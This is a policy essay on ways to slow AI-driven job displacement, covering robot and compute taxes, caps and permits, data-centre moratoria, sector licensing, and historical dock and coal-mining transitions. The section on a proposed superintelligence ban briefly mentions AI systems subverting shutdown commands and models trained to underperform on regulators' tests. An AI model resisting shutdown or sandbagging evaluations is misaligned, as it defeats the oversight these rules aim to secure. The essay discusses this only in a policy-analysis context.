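AI companies have mostly discussed taxes as a way to share the gains from AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for taxes on AI companies to fund a universal basic income, and for incentives to retain employees (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026). Anthropic has also published a list of policy ideas, which it doesn't necessarily endorse, that includes taxing automation if job losses are moderate, to offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would willingly pay a 10% token tax.

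### Taxing robots to reduce inequality

Some economists support a robot tax even if workers adjust smoothly, because it can reduce inequality. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, start from the fact that an income tax depends on what people earn, not on what job they do. (The same three economists later wrote the study of limited AI trials.)

Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and makes $30,000 a year in 1,500 hours. The government would like to give her a generous payment, but a programmer who earns $60 an hour could make the same $30,000 in 500 hours, collect the payment and take the rest of the year off. This possibility limits how generous the government can be.

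Robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive, so a robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay between them. If the tax moved the routine worker's wage to $22 an hour and the programmer's to $55, the programmer would need to work 600 hours to match the routine worker's income. Cutting her hours becomes less attractive, so the government can give the routine worker more help.

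In the December 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. The tax is temporary because older workers in the model can't change occupations, while young people can still choose theirs. Generous treatment of future routine workers would weaken young people's reason to learn other skills, so a robot tax no longer helps once the older workers retire. A government might struggle to keep to this plan, since at every later date it would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of the time.

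Gates justified his proposed robot tax as a replacement for lost income tax. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, no replacement is needed because automation raises total tax revenue.

Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without modelling how robots do their work. It shows that the best tax depends mainly on how much a technology changes wages at each income level, which economists can measure. One of the studies it uses found that adding one robot per 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. MIT News' *Should we tax robots?* reports the paper's published estimate of the best tax as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

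The best rate for a robot tax is low partly because governments can already reduce inequality with income taxes, and a robot tax adds only a little to that while making production less efficient. The rate may also fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, because each additional robot has less effect on wages when an economy already has many.

None of these rates would slow AI much. Even the highest, 5.1%, would delay adoption by less than a month if AI's price halves every year. The case for any tax of this kind depends on the technology hurting lower-paid workers most. If AI instead reduces the pay of lawyers and programmers more than that of cleaners, it will narrow the wage gap, and the same reasoning would favour a subsidy.

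### The existing tax code

Governments may already be speeding up automation by taxing labour more than capital. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax rate is around 25% on labour and closer to 5% on equipment and software. If they are right, the first step in slowing automation is to remove this tax advantage.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) disputes the estimate. Employers can deduct wages from their taxable profits immediately, and since 2025 they have been able to do the same with equipment, so he argues that this is equal treatment rather than a subsidy. He attributes the 5% figure largely to not accounting properly for the timing of deductions. He also argues that payroll taxes mostly reduce workers' pay rather than making workers more expensive to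 employ. He says the average tax rate on investment is generally between the mid-20s and the mid-30s in percentage terms.

Even if Acemoglu and his co-authors are right and employers bear the whole tax difference between workers and machines, taxing machines at 25% would make them only about 27% more expensive relative to workers. With AI's price halving every year, that would delay adoption by about four months.

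Ending the immediate deduction for data-centre equipment, as Wyden and Warner propose, would have less effect. At a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, spreading the deduction for a server over five years raises the income it must earn to break even by roughly 2% to 4%, which amounts to a delay of two to three weeks at most. Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, wants to abolish all subsidies for data centres but predicts that companies will build them anyway, in which case the government would save money without slowing them down.

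South Korea has come closest to a real test of a robot tax. In 2017, it reduced an existing tax credit for automation equipment by up to two percentage points. News reports called this the world's first robot tax, although the government was still subsidising robots. If equipment prices were falling by 10% a year, the cut would have delayed a purchase by about two months. Korean manufacturers kept adding robots, though they might have added more without the change. No study appears to have isolated the reform's effect, so it is poor evidence for or against robot taxes.

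### Replacement or assistance

A tax on tokens, software or computing power would apply equally whether a firm uses AI to replace workers or to complement them. If two law firms each spend $2,000 a month on AI that drafts contracts, they would pay the same tax even if one dismisses two of its six junior lawyers and the other keeps all six and takes on more clients. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes this its main objection, arguing that AI sometimes replaces labour and sometimes complements it, and that nobody can predict which. ITIF, a technology policy institute, adds that higher costs would discourage small firms most.

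One option is to tax companies for cutting workforce costs with AI, rather than for using AI at all. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would do this for open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company would pay only if it used such a model to reduce workforce costs. But someone would have to establish why the costs fell, and the tax would give employers a reason to deny that AI was the cause.

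A tax on all layoffs, another of Ramzanali's options, would remove the need to determine whether AI caused them. But it would also penalise firms that are losing customers, make employers more reluctant to hire, and miss the jobs that firms cut by not replacing people who leave.

Governments could instead make workers cheaper, through retention incentives or lower payroll taxes, without classifying uses of AI. American employers pay payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages. Abolishing it would delay the automation of the clerk's job by about five weeks if AI's price halves every year, the same delay as from a 7.65% tax on AI. If Michel is right that workers really bear the payroll tax, most of the benefit would eventually go into higher wages and the delay would be shorter. Either way, the government would have to replace a lot of revenue.

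Whether AI replaces workers or assists them matters less when the limit is meant to discover harms or preserve human oversight. An AI system that helps a nurse can still give bad advice or weaken her skills, so a tax on all AI use targets those problems better than it targets job losses. It would still charge the same for harmless uses as for dangerous ones. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of taxing a proxy for harm, along with the risk that companies will treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before.

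## Slowing adoption with caps, permits and staffing rules

A regulator who knew exactly how much firms gain from automating could get any speed she wanted with either a tax or a cap, because some tax rate would produce each speed. In practice she has to guess. Weitzman (1974) worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* when a wrongly set tax does more damage than a wrongly set cap.

### When to fix the speed

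Applied to slowing automation, Weitzman's result is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(C''+B'')$$

Here $\Delta$ is the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, $C$ is what slowing costs firms, and $B$ is the harm it avoids. The second derivatives $C''$ and $B''$ measure how quickly marginal cost and marginal benefit change as slowing increases. $B''$ is negative because each further reduction in speed prevents less harm than the one before. $\sigma^2$ measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. The tax is better if the cost curve bends more than the benefit curve, and the cap if it bends less.

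Suppose the gain from automating one more job falls by $10,000 for each extra percentage point of the workforce displaced per year, and the regulator's estimate of that gain is typically wrong by $10,000. A tax would then miss the intended speed by about one percentage point. In a workforce of 170 million, the tax is better than a cap by about $5 billion a year if the harm per displaced worker rises by $4,000 with each extra point, but the cap is better by about $26 billion a year if the harm rises by $40,000.

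In the first case, the tax lets firms automate more when automation is unexpectedly valuable, which is mostly the right response. In the second, the extra speed does far more harm than good. Levy Yeyati's crowded retraining queue is a reason to expect something like the second case. But the regulator still has to set the cap near the right speed without knowing the true retraining capacity.

Uncertainty about the harm from automation favours neither a tax nor a cap unless it is linked to uncertainty about firms' gains. The two are probably linked for AI, because a surprisingly good model would make automation more profitable and also leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to. Under a tax, firms would therefore automate most when automation did the most harm. Weitzman shows that this kind of link strengthens the case for a cap.

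Having many firms to regulate, however, favors a tax over separate quotas. Some firms gain much more from automating than others. A quota for each firm ignores these differences, whereas a tax lets firms automate where the gain exceeds the tax. Tradable permits would combine a fixed total with a single price, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can work better when the regulated goods are poor substitutes for one another. A thousand layoffs spread across a country are not equivalent to a thousand in one town, and trading could concentrate them there.

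A regulator worried about setting the cap much too low could offer to sell extra permits at a high fixed price. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997), a study of climate policy, finds that a strict cap does much better with such a trigger price than without one. But if harm jumps once adoption passes a certain speed, the extra permits let firms exceed that speed.

Existing rules and legislators' proposals are cruder than permits to automate, which no government sells. They apply at different stages, from building a data centre to dismissing a worker.

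| Instrument | What it slows | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | New computing capacity | Builders of large sites | In force in New York State and many localities |
| Superintelligence ban | More capable AI systems | AI developers | Federal bill |
| Driverless-vehicle permits | Growth of driverless fleets | Fleet operators | In force in California |
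| Human-only laws | Replacement of particular professions | Employers and service providers | In force in Illinois and a few other states |
| Human-in-the-loop laws | Fully automated decisions about people | Insurers, some public agencies | In force in California and several other states |
| Notice periods | Large layoffs | Larger employers | In force nationwide |
| Automation impact assessments | Changes to jobs | Employers | State bills |

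### Data centres and computing power

New York has the broadest data-centre moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62, signed on 14 July 2026, stops the state's environment department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) described a pause of up to a year. But according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order has no fixed deadline and runs until another department finishes an environmental study.

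The stated reasons are local. The order says that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large users need, and cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre requests waiting for a connection. Hochul spoke of utility bills, water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Voters elsewhere have similar concerns, including water, electricity, land and noise (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). By the day after the November elections, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

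By August, more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion of projects, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Texas had stopped connecting new ones to its grid until an audit was complete. Other states have not gone as far. Legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in 2025 and 2026, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports that Maine's governor vetoed one in April.

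Developers can avoid New York's order by designing a site for 49 megawatts or choosing one that needs only local permits. The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. In June, the state legislature passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold. The bill had not yet reached the governor on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

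A state moratorium on new data centres would be a poor way to slow adoption within that state, even if nobody evaded it. An insurer in Buffalo can replace its claims staff with a model that runs in Virginia. A national moratorium would close that route, but existing data centres would still do more work as models became more efficient. If developers halved the computation needed for a task every year, the same machines could do eight times as much work after three years.

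Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill of March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further. It would stop both the construction and the upgrading of AI data centres, and would treat neighbouring buildings under common control as one site. It would cover any site used for AI at scale, along with sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Unlike the New York order, it links the moratorium directly to jobs, because construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that included, among other things, policies to prevent job displacement by AI. Congress has not passed the bill.

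Some advocates of a conditional slowdown would cap the computing power that AI companies use for their own research, rather than the number of data centres. They would also add a tax that rises with use below the cap, and limit individual training runs as a backstop. Companies would remain free to serve customers, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from work for customers inside the same data centre. A company could also disguise an experiment as work for a friendly customer.

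### The superintelligence bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill's aim, according to the Sanders office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control".

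Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A cabinet-level agency would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

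The first definition gives the regulator a lot of control over how strictly the bill limits adoption. If she compares a model with the average person on most office tasks, some products already on sale might meet the definition, and firms would have to stop using them because the ban covers deployment. The ban might not affect anyone for some time if she instead compares the model with the best expert in every field.

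Developers could try to stay below the line by training a model to do badly on the regulator's tests. The wording on easy modification partly addresses this, since a little further training is usually enough to bring out a hidden ability, but inspectors would still have to find it. Sanders and Casar announced the bill without releasing its full text, and its support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It has not become law.

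### Permits for driverless vehicles

Regulators often control the use of a technology by licensing it one sector at a time. Driverless cars are the clearest case of permits limiting how much AI was in use. In California, one state agency issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. Another agency decides which operators may charge passengers.

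In August 2023, after several collisions, California's motor vehicle department asked the operator Cruise to halve its driverless fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night. In October it suspended the company's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. Regulators therefore adjusted the limit using evidence about each company, and they could lower it as well as raise it, unlike the cap in the theory of adaptive speed limits.

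Driverless-car permits exist for road safety, so they would not protect taxi drivers' jobs once the cars were safe. Operators can also start in states with looser requirements, as Waymo did in Arizona. A carmaker can avoid the driverless permit by keeping a person in the driver's seat and describing its system as driver assistance, as Tesla has done with Full Self-Driving. This still leaves a driver at the wheel, though the driver may not be paying attention. Bills in several states would go further and reserve commercial truck driving and other occupations for people, according to Brookings.

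### Work reserved for people

One of Illinois's two human-only laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, has been in force since August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it talk to clients in a therapeutic role, detect their emotions or make independent treatment decisions. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The law's stated purpose is to protect clients, and it does not mention therapists' jobs.

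The law restricts use of the word "therapy" more effectively than it protects demand for therapists, because it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A company can therefore market much the same chatbot as a wellness guide, and a client who can't afford a therapist can turn to a general-purpose chatbot.

The other law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, took effect in January 2026 and bars community colleges from using AI in place of a faculty member as a course's "sole source of instruction". Its sponsor, State Senator Mike Porfirio, said in a statement that he wanted to protect teachers' jobs (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Porfirio works to shield students, teachers from artificial intelligence instructors*). An opponent called the bill too vague to work (Washington Examiner, *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker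 says*).

The law doesn't limit how many courses or students a teacher can have. A college that employs ten people to teach ten sections of introductory accounting could put one of them in charge of all ten sections and let AI deliver the lectures and mark the homework. Nine jobs would be lost, even though every section would still have a qualified teacher. To limit displacement, the law would need a staffing ratio like those in some dockworkers' contracts.

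### A person who must decide

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) reserves one decision, rather than a whole occupation, for people. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, as DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains. The rule binds health plans, disability insurers and their contractors. According to Brookings, a politically mixed group of states has since passed some form of human-in-the-loop law for sensitive decisions.

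A law that requires a human to make each decision slows automation only by the time that person takes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system that flagged them for denial, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, a doctor who reviews claims for six hours a day could sign 18,000 of them, compared with 36 if she spent ten minutes reading each one. Insurers using either process could claim to have a human in the loop, but the slower process would require 500 times as many doctors for the same number of claims.

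Regulators could cap speed by setting a maximum number of decisions per reviewer per day. They could also insert cases with deliberate errors and measure how many the reviewers catch, to test whether the human check is worth having. That test matters more if the law is meant to prevent bad decisions than if it is meant to save jobs. Neither measure would help much with a reviewer who reads every case but has learned to agree with the machine.

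### Rules on dismissal

Some rules leave firms free to use AI and slow only the layoffs that follow. Federal law requires most American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. New York requires 90 days and covers smaller employers.

If AI's price halves every year, a 60-day notice period causes the same delay as a 12% tax on AI, which is longer than the delay from any of the token taxes now before Congress. But like a tax at a constant rate, a notice period doesn't lower the peak. Employers can also avoid the delay by giving notice while they are still installing the software, or by cutting jobs in small groups.

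Brookings describes state bills that would require an automation impact assessment before an employer introduces new technology that changes a job's core functions. An assessment can reveal problems and give workers time to respond. But if nobody has the power to reject it, it delays adoption only until the paperwork is done, which a consultant using a template can do quickly. By Lehr and Restrepo's reasoning, this kind of delay is also wasteful.

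### An explicit speed limit

A few people have proposed numerical limits on growth. One proposal, on an online AI safety forum, would create an international body, modelled on a central bank, to keep AI's share of the world economy growing by between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points a year. The share would grow linearly instead of exponentially, and at the upper rate it would take 80 years to rise from 2% to 50%.

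This limit would be very strict. If the share of the economy and the share of tasks were equal, it would take 52 to 79 years to go from 3.5% to 35%, the range in Levy Yeyati's model. Displacement would never exceed 0.6% of the workforce a year, less than a quarter of his reference retraining capacity. A fixed yearly increase is also loosest at the start in relative terms, because it allows AI use to grow by 30% in the first year but by barely 1% a year near the end.

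The proposal uses an economic measure because it seemed hard to game, but AI's share of the economy is difficult to define. If AI did half of all tasks at one hundredth of what people charge for the other half, it would account for only about 1% of spending, and a limit on its share of spending would never have applied. The regulator would have to value AI's work at what people used to charge for it, or count the hours of work it replaces, and firms could dispute either estimate. The proposal also leaves open how the regulator would hold growth to its target.

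Another forum writer argues that a limit must target the activity that creates the risk. If the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond human control, the limit should apply to the computing power that companies devote to research. If the danger is unemployment, it should apply to the use of powerful models, because job displacement depends on how heavily firms use them. On this view, a data-centre moratorium is a poor choice for either danger because it restricts both research and use, including harmless uses.

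Limiting one layer can affect the other, however. A company that reaches a cap on research computing could sell its unused chip capacity to customers, which would lower the price of AI and speed up displacement. A government worried about both dangers might therefore have to limit both layers.

### Review and expiry

Current limits end in different ways. In November the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to 30 June 2027, as Greenwood reported, and it must vote again to extend it further. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would continue until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. New York's order ends when officials complete a study, so a slow study prolongs the moratorium. If politicians couldn't agree, Edmond's limit would end and Sanders's would stay in place. An automatic end suits a limit whose main danger is needless cost, but if the limit guards against irreversible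 harm, it is better to require a vote to end it.

Choosing who may loosen a cap involves a similar trade-off. Weitzman observed that an executive agency can adjust a control more flexibly than a legislature, but may be more likely to give in to special interests. As a compromise, the legislature could set the cap's purpose and range, and the agency could move the cap within that range when published evidence met a test fixed beforehand. The test should match the purpose. If a cap exists to relieve the retraining queue, the test for loosening it should be shorter waiting times rather than the passage of, say, two years.

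Ending a cap all at once can undo much of its benefit. Suppose AI has reached 10% of its eventual adoption, firms would follow Levy Yeyati's fast path without a cap, and a cap holds displacement to 2.6% of the workforce a year for four years. By then adoption has reached about 40%, close to the steepest part of the adoption curve. If the cap ends and firms resume the fast path from there, displacement jumps to 8.4% a year and soon reaches 8.75%, the same peak as without a cap. If firms have spent the four years preparing and catch up immediately, they displace another 16% of the workforce.

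Raising the cap by a quarter each year would keep annual displacement below about 6.3% and finish the transition in roughly four and a half more years, compared with about eight if the cap stayed at 2.6%. Raising it would still displace workers faster than the original retraining capacity allows, so it makes sense only if the government has used the time to expand that capacity.

The price of tradable permits would show how much firms would pay to adopt AI faster. A price near zero would mean that the cap no longer slows adoption and can end safely, while a high price would warn that adoption will surge once the cap ends. Permits could also cause a surge if firms were allowed to save them up. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports saving unused permits for pollutants that accumulate but not for those that don't. Displacement is closer to the second type, because much of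 the harm comes from too many people losing their jobs in the same year. Each permit should therefore expire at the end of the year it covers.

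## Earlier attempts to slow one industry: docks and coal mines

American dockworkers and German coal miners both bargained over how quickly their jobs would disappear, long enough ago that the results can now be seen. The dockworkers faced new machinery, and the miners faced cheap imported coal and oil. Both agreements focused on protecting existing workers. Employers paid for this protection on the docks, while taxpayers paid for most of it in the coalfields.

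### The West Coast docks

Until 1960, union work rules held back mechanisation in American Pacific ports. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes the main ones. Sling loads had been limited to 2,100 pounds since 1937. Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, often had to take cargo off its pallet, set it on the dock and stack it on a pallet again. By custom, eight men worked in a ship's hold where four could often have managed.

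The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) gave up most of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could bring in labour-saving machines and cut the gang in the hold to four when machines did the lifting. If the two sides disagreed about staffing for a new method, the employer could use its own number until the grievance procedure settled it. The union kept a ban on "speed up", meaning an onerous workload for an individual worker.

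In return, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million already in a fund, making $29 million in all. The yearly payment was about 5% of what they spent on longshore labour. About $3 million a year went on early retirement, death benefits and similar payments, and $2 million on guaranteeing 35 hours' pay a week. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and applied only if mechanisation had reduced the work, not if trade had fallen.

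The agreement therefore removed a brake on the technology and protected a fixed group of workers from the effects. Keesling's figures show what followed:

| | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, millions of weighted tons | 19.9 | 26.7 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked, millions | 23.8 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.31 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
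| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $4.85 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

Up to 1965, productivity grew by 5.5% a year and cargo by 6.1%, so the amount of work hardly changed and the pay guarantee was never used. In 1966 the fund paid out the unspent $13 million, $1,223 per man, and the new contract dropped the guarantee.

Productivity growth then rose to about 13% a year as containers spread. Cargo grew more slowly, so by 1977 the hours worked had halved. With the same rise in productivity but cargo still at its 1960 level, hours would have fallen by 82%. Growing trade protected the longshoremen at least as much as the agreement did.

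Consumer prices roughly doubled over the period, so labour cost per hour rose by more than 80% after inflation. Employers also gained. Keesling cites an estimate of a $120 million net gain by 1966, while *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the San Francisco history site FoundSF, puts the saving at about $200 million.

Much of the reduction in the labour force came from retirement. A man of 65 with 25 years' service could retire with a bonus of about $7,900. From 1966 he could retire at 62 with $13,000, but lost $83.33 of it for each month he stayed on after qualifying. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a critical account, points out that the original bonus helped only men who had entered the industry before 1948. According to Air Freight News, the union's research director concluded that membership had fallen but nobody had been laid off.

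The peace ended when containers let employers move work off the docks. Warehouse workers from another union, the Teamsters, could pack a container inland and send it to the ship ready to load. The longshoremen struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics report *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974). They won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week and a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port. A federal judge soon ruled the tax illegal. The 1973 contract added a rule that the registered workforce could shrink only through normal attrition, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

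### The East and Gulf Coast contract

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have restricted the machinery itself. The *Master Contract* between the employers' alliance USMX and the International Longshoremen's Association runs from October 2024 to September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and remote-controlled cranes for unloading ships. The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

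Partial automation is possible but slow. Before buying new technology that affects jobs, an employer must agree on staffing levels with the union. The two sides have 120 days to negotiate locally, and a joint committee then has 30 days to settle what remains. There are another 30 days to take the case to arbitration, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The process can take seven months, not counting the hearing.

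The union can't veto partial automation, because the arbitrator makes the final decision, but it can influence how many people work with the machines. For example, employers may install new remote-controlled gantry cranes to stack containers, but they must provide at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, even if one person could handle several cranes.

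An employer that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That equals the basic pay of about 32 full-time dockworkers at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so a large terminal might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The stronger deterrent is probably the union's right to stop work if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation.

The clearest known effect is a limit on what employers may build. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says the deal's automation language, partly carried over from earlier contracts, rules out terminals like one in Long Beach, California, where driverless trucks and cranes replace human operators. The effect on the number of jobs is harder to establish because dock work depends heavily on trade. Air Freight News argues that resistance to automation kept East and Gulf Coast ports from making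 the gains that West Coast ports made in the 1960s, but it also attributes those gains to growing trade with Asia.

USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) required every port to report its roster, hours and wages to a shared database by October 2025. Combining these records with cargo figures should provide better evidence, because a researcher could then compare hours worked per container at ports with different rules.

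The contract also makes automation more attractive by raising wages. After a three-day strike, the union won an increase in the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, Fortune (2025) reported. A machine that cost the same as a dockworker at the old wage would cost 38% less than a dockworker at the new wage. If the bans lapse in 2030, employers will have a stronger reason to automate than they had in 2024.

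Another part of the contract shows how inflation can erode a fixed charge. Since 1960, employers have paid $1 a ton on containerised cargo that the union's members do not pack or unpack. Inflation has removed about nine tenths of the charge's value, and later contracts added further charges instead of raising it.

### German hard coal

German hard-coal mining peaked in 1957, when it produced 150 million tons and employed just over 600,000 people. By the mid-1960s it could no longer compete with imports, according to IDDRI (2018), a French policy institute, and subsidies kept output close to consumption until 1990. Oei (2020), an energy economist, found that domestic coal cost up to four times as much as imported coal. Oei (2019) gives approximate mining employment in the two main regions:

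| | Ruhr | Saarland |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 500,000 | 65,000 |
| 1967 | 230,000 | 32,500 |
| 1977 | 150,000 | 22,000 |
| 2017 | 4,500 | 139 |

The World Resources Institute's *Germany* puts the Ruhr's coal workforce at about 24,000 in 2007. That year the federal government announced that it would end the subsidies in 2018, and the last pit closed on schedule.

*German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021) describes how governments managed the decline of German coal mining. They taxed imported oil, paid companies to close capacity, and subsidised sales to steelmakers and power stations. Miners who changed jobs could receive wage subsidies, travel costs and help with rent. From 1971, underground miners who lost their jobs at 50 or older, and surface workers who lost theirs at 57 or older, could receive payments for up to five years until their pensions began. Workers' representatives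 held half the seats on the supervisory boards of large mining companies, so managers could not easily push through compulsory redundancies.

Furnaro and colleagues say that no miner became unemployed directly. This fits the later decades better than the 1960s, when governments gave severance pay and unemployment allowances to miners who had lost their jobs. Those payments suggest that some miners did not move straight to other work or a pension.

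Protecting the miners did not protect everyone in the region. Unemployment in the Ruhr rose from 1.6% in 1973 to 15.1% in 1987, and reached 16.4% in 2005. The decline of steel contributed, but the way governments slowed the decline of coal probably did too. Coal and steel companies owned much of the land. Some refused to sell it because new employers would have competed for their skilled workers, and other firms settled outside the region.

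Estimates of the total cost range from about €200 billion since 1957, cited in Regions Beyond Coal's *Just transition for regions and generations*, to Oei's 2020 figure of at least €330 billion in direct and indirect subsidies. That is between €330,000 and €550,000 for every job that existed in 1957. The last stage cost more per worker. A World Bank review on the Transparency Partnership website cites a German parliamentary estimate of €38 billion for 2006 to 2018, or about €1.2 million for each of the roughly 32,000 miners employed in 2007. Much of the subsidy covered losses on the coal itself, so the miners received only part of it.

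### British coal

Britain closed its coal mines much faster. The government began withdrawing its support in 1985, after a year-long strike, and a third of the mines closed within two years. Between 1984 and 1994, the number of wage earners in the industry fell from over 180,000 to 10,000, according to *How do past global experiences of coal phase-out inform China's domestic approach*.

Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022), in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal*, used payroll records to follow 2,152 miners who lost their jobs between 1979 and 1995. They compared each miner with a similar manual worker in manufacturing. The miners' earnings fell by 80% to 90% in the first year and were still 20% to 30% lower after 15 years. Over the whole period, the miners lost the equivalent of four to six years of their earlier pay. A study of ordinary mass layoffs in the United States found a loss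 of 1.7 years' pay over 20 years.

The top of that range comes from counting anyone who disappears from the payroll records as earning nothing, although some had probably become self-employed. Even on that assumption, about two thirds of the loss comes from lower wages and a third from lack of work. Miners who found other jobs earned about 40% less at first.

Many miners never went back to work. Rud and colleagues cite a study which found that only about 30% of people who were miners in 1981 had a job ten years later. Around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. The World Bank review reports that decades after the closures, the coalfields still had fewer jobs for their population, worse health and higher unemployment than the country as a whole.

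### Speed or money

German miners clearly fared better than British ones, but the comparison does not show that speed was the reason. West Germany lost about 313,000 hard-coal jobs between 1957 and 1967, or 31,000 a year. Britain lost about 17,000 a year between 1984 and 1994, from a national workforce of similar size. Britain's decline was faster only as a share of the industry's jobs, at 25% a year compared with 7%.

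The first decade of decline in German coal mining caused little unemployment because the economy was booming and steel and metal firms hired the miners. Unemployment in the Ruhr rose later, when mining was shrinking more slowly but the steel industry was also in trouble. This supports Levy Yeyati's argument that the tolerable speed of change depends on how many workers other employers can absorb, and suggests that this number can change greatly within ten years.

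Germany also spent far more money, which can let an industry shrink quickly without redundancies. Suppose a company's workers are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65. If it stops recruiting and waits for people to retire at 65, its workforce shrinks by 2.5% of the original number each year. If the government pays for everyone aged 50 or over to retire, the company can lose 37.5% at once without dismissing anybody. Someone who looked only at redundancies would conclude that both policies had spared the workers, although the second cut the workforce much faster.

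Because they retired early, many German miners left the labour force, as many British miners did. The Germans left on better terms, but a study that counted only people in work would not show that difference.

Rud and colleagues' estimate measures the cost of losing a mining job in a collapsing industry, not the extra cost of losing it quickly. They compared miners with manufacturing workers, since Britain had no miners whose pits closed slowly. Rud and colleagues also can't say why the losses were so large. If mining wages were higher because the work was dangerous or the union had bargaining power, a miner who left after a slow decline would have lost that extra pay too.

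Other closures add a little evidence. According to the World Bank review, good planning allowed the Netherlands to reduce coal mining over ten years without severe lasting harm or high costs. East Germany's mines for lignite, a softer coal, lost more than 100,000 workers between 1989 and 1994, but so much else in the economy collapsed at the same time that the effect of speed can't be isolated.

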